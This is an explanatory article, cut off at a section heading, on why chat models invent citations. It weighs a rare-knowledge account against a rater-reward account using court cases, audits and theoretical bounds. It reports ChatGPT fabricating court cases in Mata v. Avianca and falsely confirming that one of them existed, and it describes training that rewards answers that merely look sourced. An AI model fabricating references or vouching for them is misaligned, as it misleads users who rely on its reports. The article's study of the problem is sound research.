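# Why language models invent citations: rare knowledge or unchecked ratings

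## What an invented citation is and how a chat model writes one

An invented citation is a reference to a paper, book or court case that does not exist. Researchers usually call these hallucinated or fabricated citations. Chat models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write them in the correct format and with believable names, so a reader cannot tell them from real ones without looking them up. Some explanations of why models do this focus on what a model fails to learn, and others on what its training rewards.

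The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. The airline, Avianca, answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the treaty's two-year limit for suing, and he needed supporting cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, drawing partly on Schwartz's chat history.

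Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it replied with general remarks on the treaty and bankruptcy but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and according to Castel, ChatGPT made them up.

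Neither Avianca's lawyers nor Judge Castel could find most of the cases in the brief, so Castel ordered copies. Schwartz and a colleague handed in excerpts of opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, it answered that the case existed and was in the main legal databases. The lawyers eventually conceded that six of the decisions did not exist. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they kept defending the cases after the court questioned them. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty.

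### Four errors in one fake opinion

The *Varghese* text cites other decisions, and Castel looked those up too. These citations include four different errors that people tend to all call "fake citations".

| Error | Citation in the *Varghese* text | What Castel found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented citation | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | No such case; *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* stands at that volume and page |
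| Partly wrong citation | *In re PPI Enterprises*, 324 F.3d 197, as a Second Circuit decision | A real case, but the Third Circuit decided it |
| Real work that does not support the claim | *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039, on bankruptcy | A real case about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct |
| Invented quotation from a real work | *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | A real case that does not contain the quoted words |

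A lookup exposes an invented case in seconds, but only a careful reading of the decision shows that a real case does not support the point it is cited for, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. Invented cases seem to be the most common of these errors in court filings. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in filings and classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misrepresented real ones and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

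Invented citations are harder to separate from partly wrong ones than the table suggests. A citation may, for example, give a real title but list people who didn't write the paper. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a substantial mismatch of authors as a hallucinated citation but ignores a wrong year or venue. Other auditors count only titles that match no publication. Two published rates can therefore differ simply because the studies used different definitions. According to the summary in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), Ansari examined 100 faulty citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, classed 66% of them as total inventions, and found several wrong fields in all 100.

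### Writing a reference from memory

A language model writes text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, given the text so far, and then picks one. It writes a reference the same way, from the surname and year to the title, journal, volume and page. If a work appeared very often in training, one continuation at each step has nearly all the probability, and the model writes the true reference. For other works, the model has still learned the format. It has learned, for example, that an airline case has a passenger's surname on one side of the "v." and a carrier on the other, followed by a volume number, "F.3d" and a page number. Many surnames are then about equally likely, so the model picks one and continues with text that fits it. No step checks whether the cited work exists.

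Two of the citations in the *Varghese* text are partly correct. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT cited it as 516 F.3d 1237, which put it in a different court and twelve years later. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is a real case at 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT gave 330 B.R. 466. In both, only the name and volume number are right. Most likely, the model had kept a fragment of each reference and filled the gaps from the usual pattern of legal citations.

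Invented references in published papers follow the same pattern. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the author names in them were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher's profile. When the names did match, they belonged to people with 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real citations, as one would expect if the model fills in names it has often seen in the field. Many sciences also list the senior researcher last by convention, and this ordering was 12 percentage points weaker in the invented references than in real ones.

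Academic search assistants give a model little opportunity to invent a citation, because it chooses among existing works. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, describes how these assistants typically work. The program first retrieves real records and labels them, the model drafts an answer and attaches a label to each claim, and ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools through a checker, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records. The probe was small and informal, as Tay says, but the few earlier tests he cites had similar results.

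Search does not guarantee that a retrieved paper supports the sentence that cites it. It also depends on an accurate index, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. They suggest, without testing this, that assistants that gather citations from the live web may partly explain why invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024. Still, a model with a working search tool and a check on its output differs from one that recalls citations from memory, and the dispute over causes is about the second kind.

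### Two stages of training and two accounts

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and other documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn it into an assistant. They train it to imitate sample answers, and they apply preference training, in which someone compares two answers to the same question and the model learns to give answers more like the preferred one.

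The people who make these comparisons are called raters, and a model that does the same job is called an AI judge. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers often train another model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model then scores the chat model's attempts during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference training.

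According to the rare-knowledge account, models invent citations because most papers and cases appeared too rarely in their pretraining data for them to recall. When asked for one of these works, a model has only the general pattern of a reference to follow, so it makes up details to fit.

According to the rater-reward account, models invent citations because raters preferred answers with citations and did not check them. Preference training then taught the model to give answers that look sourced rather than admit it has no source.

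### A rate with two factors

One short formula has room for both accounts. Consider requests that call for a reference and that the model must answer from memory. Let *u* be the share of them for which it cannot recall a suitable work, whether because it never learned one well enough or because none exists. Let *a* be the chance that it writes a reference anyway in that situation. The alternative is abstention: it declines, or admits that it can recall none. Then

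invention rate per request = *u* × *a*

If *u* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.9, the model invents a citation in 36% of requests. Halving *u*, so that the model can recall a suitable work in half of the requests where it used to fail, lowers the rate to 18%. Keeping *u* at 0.4 and cutting *a* to 0.1 lowers the rate to 4%, even though the model knows nothing new.

The rate per citation is different. If each request yields at most one reference and the model always cites a work it can recall, 100 requests in the starting case produce 60 real references and 36 invented ones, so 37.5% of the citations are invented. With *a* at 0.1, 4 of 64 citations are invented, or about 6%. Studies sometimes report one rate and sometimes the other.

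The rare-knowledge account is mainly about *u*, and the rater-reward account is mainly about *a*. The match is loose, because *a* need not come from raters. A base model that reaches the words "as the court held in" will probably go on to name a case, even though no rater has ever scored its output. The person asking matters too. Schwartz's first prompt produced no citations, and the invented ones came only after he demanded cases.

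Because the rate of invented citations is a product of two factors, there is no unique way to divide it into a percentage for each cause. Suppose a developer makes both of the changes above, and the rate falls from 36% to 2%. If better recall comes first, it removes 18 points and the added abstention removes 16. If abstention comes first, it removes 32 points and better recall removes 2. The total is 34 points either way, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one order. An experiment can, however, measure how much the rate changes when one factor changes and the other is held fixed.

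### How many get through

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the standard count for the courts. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up, including false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as invented ones. Apart from a few judgment calls, it leaves out mere accusations. The list had 1,455 decisions in mid-May 2026 and about 1,600, from 35 countries, when AFP reported on it in June (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (ABA Journal, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

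The total number of cases is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the unfinished fourth quarter when Robert wrote. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline. The latest counts may still rise as he finds more decisions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The largest audit of the scientific record is by Zhao and colleagues, who checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. Such a search always misses some real references, because a title is garbled or a journal is obscure. So they used the share of failures before chat models came into use as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of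 references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository of working papers in the social sciences and law. Assuming the trend up to August held until December, they estimate that there were 146,932 invented citations across four collections in all of 2025.

In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues described checking 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers. They identified 4,046 as invented, in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A second audit by Topaz's team, published in November, covered 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering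 and computing. The share with a suspect reference rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026, and two experts who examined a sample of 400 suspect references confirmed 85.8% as invented, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026).

The two audits of biomedical papers found very different rates. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central comes to about 14 invented references per 100 papers, at roughly 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers at the end of 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. The *Lancet* audit left out every reference without a PubMed identifier, and the team estimated how many of its flagged references were really invented, but not how many invented references it missed, as Practical Neurology noted. A made-up paper will often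 have no PubMed identifier. Both teams found a steep rise, and that finding is more reliable than either rate.

None of these figures estimates *u* × *a*, because they count only the invented citations that someone failed to catch. An invented citation reaches a journal only if a model writes it, an author pastes it in, and no author, reviewer or editor removes it. It reaches Charlotin's list only if the person filing it misses it and the court catches it. The counts also depend on how many people use chat models for this work and which models they use, so they can rise even while the models improve. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave recent models the prompts from a 2023 study that had found 55% of ChatGPT's citations to be fake. They rarely saw invented citations, although some models still produced them. Journals show the opposite trend. According to UA.News'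 *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, Topaz's explanation is that more authors now write with language models, and not always with the newest ones.

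## Why a model cannot recall papers and cases it rarely saw

For the rare-knowledge account to hold, most papers and cases must appear only a few times in the training text, and their details must follow no rule that would let a model work them out. Pretraining must also lead the model to spread probability over many plausible references when it cannot tell which is real. Almost all plausible references are false, so one picked from that spread is usually invented.

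### Details that follow no rule

A model that has learned arithmetic can judge that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having read that statement. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts systematic and contrast them with arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can know only if it has read them. Citations are mostly arbitrary. Even a model that knows aviation law well cannot work out that *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* starts on page 217 of volume 516, because the page depends on what the publisher printed before it.

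Some parts of a citation are easier to guess than others. A paper on heart failure probably appeared in a medical journal, but its subject gives no clue to the fourth author. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models biomedical passages with one reference missing and asked them to supply it without web search. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The wrong lists typically had the right first author followed by made-up names. This is consistent with authors being harder to guess, although a list also has more chances for error. If a list has six names and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole list is right only 53% of the time. Identifiers are even more arbitrary. A PubMed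 number is a serial number unrelated to the paper's content, and one model attached the number of an orthodontics paper to the exact title of a cardiovascular study.

False references also far outnumber real ones. Suppose a narrow topic has 100 plausible first authors, 1,000 plausible titles, 10 journals and 50 volumes. These combine into 50 million possible references, even without page numbers. If perhaps a thousand of them exist, a random guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries.

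Models do seem to spread their guesses widely. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used were originally published with an invented reference. If models mostly repeated fakes they had read, they should often have reproduced these references, but they rarely did. The average similarity between the new titles and the published ones was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

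### The share of facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a theorem that depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. In their sense, a language model is calibrated if the facts it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gives some group of statements too much probability could predict its training text better by giving them less.

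The theorem also uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a training text with 10,000 mentions of court cases, 2,000 might be the only mention of their case. A mention picked at random then has a 20% chance of being of a case that appears nowhere else in the text. So if the text continued, about 20% of the next mentions would be of cases that had not come up before. This is a share of mentions, so a case mentioned 500 times counts 500 times as much as a case mentioned once.

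A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to cases it has never seen. It has no way of knowing which unseen cases are real, and the false ones far outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to cases that do not exist. In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

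Here *F* is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. The last two terms are usually small. With a million documents, 7/√*n* is 0.7 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the share seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

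Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the bound. They used film records, which, like references, have several fields (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). They trained very simple models on 10,000 records at a time and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem predicts a rise, but this one was only half as steep as the share seen once would suggest, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. The share seen once is therefore a poor guide to the exact error rate, even in the laboratory.

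### Papers that appear more than once

People often cite this theorem to explain invented citations, but Kalai and Vempala doubt that it does. Authors and publishers want readers to find their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on the authors' CVs, on a university website and in several indexes. Apart from very recent work, few papers should appear only once in a training set that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as the cause instead. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters must also store everything else it learns.

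Most published papers appear more than once in training text, so the rare-knowledge account cannot rely on works that appear exactly once. "Rarely saw" has to mean "saw too seldom for this particular model to retain". Some works may have lower counts than this suggests, because developers remove duplicates from training text. Court decisions also lack authors who advertise them, and a minor trial court ruling may well appear in only one or two places that a developer can collect.

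That version is weaker, because no theorem establishes how many appearances are enough. The number presumably depends on the model's size and training. But this version still predicts that errors should fall gradually as papers become better known, and that a larger model trained on the same text should recall more of them.

### A yes/no test for real references

Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general result, which does not depend on how often a fact appears. They compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of saying whether a given statement is true. If a model's probabilities cannot separate real references from false ones, the model will also generate false ones. Their inequality is

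err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set, and "iiv" is short for "Is it valid?". As an illustration, a topic might have 1,000 real references and a million plausible false ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | The set of real references | 1,000 items |
| E | The set of plausible but false references | 1,000,000 items |
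| err | The probability that a reference the model generates is false | At least 0.299 |
| err_iiv | The model's error rate on the yes/no test | 0.15 |
| δ | Miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the references it recognises and their actual share of real text | 0 |

Half of the items on the yes/no test are references taken from real text, and half are false references picked at random. The model counts as recognising a reference if it gives that reference a probability above 1/|E|, here one in a million. Suppose it recognises none of the false references and misses the real ones that account for 30% of mentions. Real references make up half of the test, so its error rate is half of 30%, or 15%. The inequality then gives 2 × 0.15 − 0.001 − 0 = 0.299, so at least 29.9% of the references it generates are false.

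The model is calibrated, so it gives 70% of its probability to the references it recognises and 30% to everything else. There are fewer than 1,000 unrecognised real references, and each gets a probability of at most one in a million, so together they get less than 0.1%. The rest, at least 29.9%, goes to false references.

The inequality holds whatever the reason for the model's failure on the test. The reference may have been missing from the training data, or it may have appeared ten times and the model lacked the capacity to retain it. Kalai and colleagues treat the second kind of failure as a "poor model". If no model of a given design can get below some error rate on the test, models of that design will produce false output at a rate at least roughly twice as high. The inequality can therefore cover forgotten papers as well as unseen ones, which the earlier theorem cannot. But it gives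 no figure for references until someone measures err_iiv, which requires a large set of plausible fakes and access to the model's probabilities.

### How errors compound across fields

A reference is correct only if every field is right. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a model half remembers a paper and has these chances of getting each field right when all earlier fields are right: author 0.9, title 0.8, journal 0.95, volume 0.7 and pages 0.6. It gets both author and title right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts, but all five fields right in only 29%. In the other 43%, it cites a real paper with a wrong journal, volume or page number. In the remaining 28%, it gets the author or title wrong, and the paper it describes usually does not exist. If a famous paper has a 0.99 chance at every field, the whole reference is right 95% of the time.

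The chances in this example depend on the earlier fields. Once a model has written a title that no paper has, no volume or page number can be correct, so errors should come in clusters. Some measurements suggest that they do. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models on nine fields per reference and found that 83.6% of fields were right. If errors were independent, about 20% of references would have been entirely correct, but 50.9% were. Author, title and venue tended to be wrong together, as if the model had described another paper, while other references had a single error. However, these models could search the web, so some of the errors may not have come from memory.

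In the data from Topaz and colleagues, errors in different fields look closer to independent. The accuracy rates for journal, year and author list multiply to about 48%, and 48.3% of those references were right in every field. But author lists caused nearly all the failures, so this is a weak test of whether errors cluster.

Writing a citation field by field also helps explain why a real author so often appears beside a false title. If a researcher has written 40 papers and the training text mentions each five times, the researcher's name appears 200 times but each title only five. A model can link the name firmly to a subject without retaining any of the titles. It then writes the real name and adds a title typical of that subject. Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he completed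 at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but a year that was off by one. The other two models also gave false titles about algorithms or machine learning, with the wrong university and year.

The invented film records are the simplest example of this blending. The models that Miao and Kearns used generated each field from only the one before it, so every pair of neighbouring fields in an invented record came from a real record, and only the full combination was false.

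Kalai and colleagues argue that writing word by word does not in itself make a model invent citations, even though a model that has already written a name and a year must continue somehow. Any set of probabilities over whole references can also be expressed as a series of next-word probabilities, so a model with perfect knowledge could write one word at a time and never make a mistake. Kalai and Vempala accept this statistical point but allow that real models, which have limited computing power at each step, may still start sentences they cannot finish truthfully.

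### Calibration after post-training

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so they imply errors only if the model is roughly calibrated. That is a fair assumption for a base model, but post-training has other aims. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 shows good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. In the example with 1,000 real references, a model that generated only the references it recognises would give 100% of its probability to references that make up 70% of real text. δ would then be 0.3, and the lower bound on errors would disappear. This is why Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a very bad model of ordinary text.

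A poorly calibrated model can avoid inventing things, but it won't necessarily do so. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's setting without requiring calibration. They consider the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data, and prove that nearly all of that share is likely to be false. The model can rule out such falsehoods only by never producing anything new. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false because false statements far outnumber true ones. If it puts its probability on one, it has no basis for picking a true one.

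This result also covers papers that were in the training data but that the model cannot recall, because the reference it invents instead is still absent from that data. But the result assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This is too strict for references, since a paper on heart failure is more likely to appear in a cardiology journal than in a law review. The result also assumes that the model writes something new, and why it does so is much of what needs explaining about invented citations.

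Miao and Kearns tried to reduce errors by deliberately miscalibrating models. They repeated 5% of the training examples ten times, so that the model favoured facts it had learned well. In T5-Small, a small language model, false output fell by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, it fell by only 8–10%, and this required repeating the examples early in training. Late repetition increased it. So calibration does lead to some false statements, but how much miscalibration reduces them depends heavily on the model.

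### When the model may say "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem has no questions in it and no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both. In their version, each question has one correct answer that follows no pattern, and the training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes "I don't know", which never counts as an error. With 99% probability,

err ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

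where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, *m* is 364. If *s* is 20% and there are 100 million examples, a calibrated model still gives a wrong answer at least 18% of the time.

Letting a model abstain does not remove the floor, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text. If "I don't know" replaced half the answers that appear only once in that text, *s* would fall to 10% and the floor would fall with it. But published text hardly ever has "I don't know" in place of a reference, because an author who cannot remember a paper looks it up or leaves it out.

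### Why the model guesses at all

This argument is almost entirely about *u*, the share of requests for which the model cannot recall a suitable work. It explains why a guess is usually wrong, but it has much less bearing on *a*, the chance that the model writes a reference anyway. A base model writes one because it imitates documents that have a reference wherever one belongs. Post-training can teach a chat model to decline, so the argument does not explain why a chat model guesses instead.

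Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The rarity of the fact explains why the dates were wrong, but not why the model answered anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to give a reference. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 24 of the 26 models declined in fewer than 3% of responses, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 also had the lowest invention rate, at 10.2% of all responses, although 21.3% of the references it gave were invented. This comparison can't isolate the effect of declining because the models differ in too many other ways.

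Some experiments don't let the model decline to answer. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how a paper's citation count relates to invented citations. It told the model to return references in a fixed data format with no explanations, which in effect ruled out "I don't know". Such a design keeps *a* close to 1, so it can show how well a model remembers papers, but not how often the model would guess if it were free to decline.

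## Whether invention rises as the cited work gets rarer

If models invent citations because they cannot recall rare works, they should invent more when a request calls for rarer works. Testing this directly requires counting how often the training text mentions each work, but the developers of the leading chat models do not publish that text. Researchers have therefore counted documents in the training text of older, open models, or used stand-ins for rarity such as a paper's citation count, the familiarity of a topic or the level of a court. Several also measured wrong details in references to real works, which may not follow the same pattern as invention.

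### Accuracy and the number of training documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested models whose training text is public, using trivia questions rather than citations. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is rough, because when the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

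To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the team looked at human annotators who could read the background text. These annotators did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The team then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document from the training text (about 30% of it), and trained a new model of 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. The new model was much less accurate than the original on questions that had once had many matching documents, and both models did badly on questions that had always had few. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so the deletions may not account for the whole drop.

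They also found that when the two names in a question appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy. Likewise, a researcher's fame should not help a model much with the title of that researcher's least-known paper.

BLOOM had no preference training, so raters cannot have caused this pattern. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, which made the model unlikely to abstain. So the experiments are good evidence that *u*, the share of requests for which a model cannot recall what it needs, rises with rarity. They do not measure invention, because a wrong answer about Dante's birthplace is usually a real city.

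### How accurately GPT-4.1 cites well-known papers

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) examines the same question for academic references. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar, mainly by title. Of these, 15 were fully correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were invented. The prompt allowed the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure. In one invented reference, it left out the volume and pages but still supplied four authors, a title and a journal.

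For each reference to a real paper, Niimi then scored its similarity to the true reference, with 1 meaning a near-perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On the fitted line, the expected score rises by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations, from 0.53 at 100 citations to 0.74 at 1,000. Scores for less-cited papers scatter widely around the line. The correlation is based on 81 references, although 15 and 68 add up to 83, and Niimi does not explain the difference.

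*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, a longer analysis of the same 100 references, breaks down the 68 partly wrong ones by bibliographic field. The model got titles and first authors right even for papers with fairly few citations. It rarely got the full list of co-authors or the journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and it often got volume and page numbers wrong even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that blogs and lecture notes mention a paper's title and first author, while volume and page numbers appear almost only in reference lists. If that is right, rarity varies by field even within a single reference.

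The publication year was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.04 between its accuracy and the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when research on the topic was most active. But the model may simply have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and contained a sample record dated 2023. In all four of the errors that Niimi prints beside the true reference, the model wrote 2023, for papers that came out in 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

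Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve. Niimi interprets it as the point where the model starts to move from making up references to recalling them. The second is about 1,200 citations, where Niimi says the model begins to reproduce references almost word for word. Niimi took this figure from the plot, where scores cluster near 1 from roughly 1,000 citations, and the least-cited paper in the cluster had 1,248. But having that many citations does not guarantee a near-perfect reference, since the paper's own examples of errors include works with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

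Both thresholds, like the correlation, come only from references to papers that exist. They show how accurately a model cites a real paper as the paper becomes better known, but not when it invents one.

### The citation count of a paper that does not exist

One of Niimi's comparisons does include the invented references. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was fully correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented, and split the references at the median citation count of 818. The high-citation group averaged 1.245 points and the low-citation group 0.725.

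An invented paper has no citation count, so it should not belong to either group. Yet Niimi's statistical test has 98 degrees of freedom, so it included all 100 references. Neither paper explains how the 17 invented ones got a count. If they were given zero, the obvious choice, they would all fall in the low-citation group, and that group would score worse even if a work's fame had no effect on invention.

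The two averages fit a high group of 49 references with 61 points in total and a low group of 51 references with 37 points. Even if no reference in the low group was fully correct, 14 must have scored 0, and each fully correct one would add another 0. So the low group contained at least 14 of the 17 invented references, and possibly all of them. Without the invented references, the gap between the group averages shrinks from 0.52 points to somewhere between 0.16 and 0.33. The remaining gap is again a difference in accuracy among papers that exist.

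Lenient matching of references to papers can create the same illusion, by making invention look rarer around famous papers than it is. GPT-4.1 produced the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which belongs to no paper, with a list of authors taken from Ian Goodfellow's work on that subject. Niimi matched this to a 2020 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues with 19,612 citations and counted the reference as partly wrong. An auditor who went strictly by title would have called it invented. In a field without a similar famous paper, such a mixture would probably have matched nothing, and Niimi would have counted it as invented.

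A much larger dataset has a related gap. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) used reference lists that GPT-4o had written from memory for 10,000 published papers, and repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier work that they summarise, the references models suggested had more citations than those human authors had chosen. This would be expected if a model could recall only well-known papers, but also if it had perfect recall and a bias towards famous ones. These comparisons also leave out invented references, because they cover only references that match a database record. For 779 of the GPT-4o lists and 89 of the Claude lists, no reference matched at all.

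An invented paper has no citation count, but researchers can get around this by choosing the target paper before the model answers. Topaz and colleagues did this when they removed a known reference from a passage and asked the model to supply it. The removed paper has a citation count whatever the model writes, so a researcher could use this method to compare invention rates for widely cited and rarely cited papers.

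### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) varied the topic of the request in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, choosing three mental disorders that differ in how much the public and researchers know about them. Major depressive disorder is the best known, binge eating disorder is in the middle, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, is the least studied. For each disorder, they asked GPT-4o for a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments, each citing at least 20 peer-reviewed sources. They then searched for all 176 resulting references in several databases and, where necessary, in the journals themselves.

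| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews | Real references without errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

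The rates in the table are shares of citations. The abstract gives 59% for the last cell, but the detailed counts add up to 10 of 34, or 29%.

This is better evidence on invention than Niimi's, because the researchers set the familiarity of the topic in advance and counted invented references directly. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder, and even fewer have for body dysmorphic disorder. If the rare-knowledge account is right, invention rates should rise in that order. They did in the general reviews, from 3% to 17% to 32%. In the specialised reviews, however, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references for binge eating disorder and 24% for body dysmorphic disorder.

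With so few references, that reversal could be chance. GPT-4o may also have left out references it would otherwise have invented, since it gave only 17 in the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, fewer than the 20 it was told to supply. The evidence for the main result is also weaker than the number of references suggests, because the significance tests treat all 176 as independent, but they come from six texts, one for each prompt. If GPT-4o invents a research group early in a review, it may well cite that group again. Linardon and colleagues acknowledge that a second run of the same prompts might have given different rates.

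The table also shows that accuracy of detail can vary widely while the rate of invention barely changes. GPT-4o invented almost the same share of references for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, but 60% of the real references were free of errors for binge eating disorder and only 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Niimi's correlation of 0.75, which is based on accuracy of detail, therefore cannot establish a relation between rarity and invention.

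### Famous and obscure court cases

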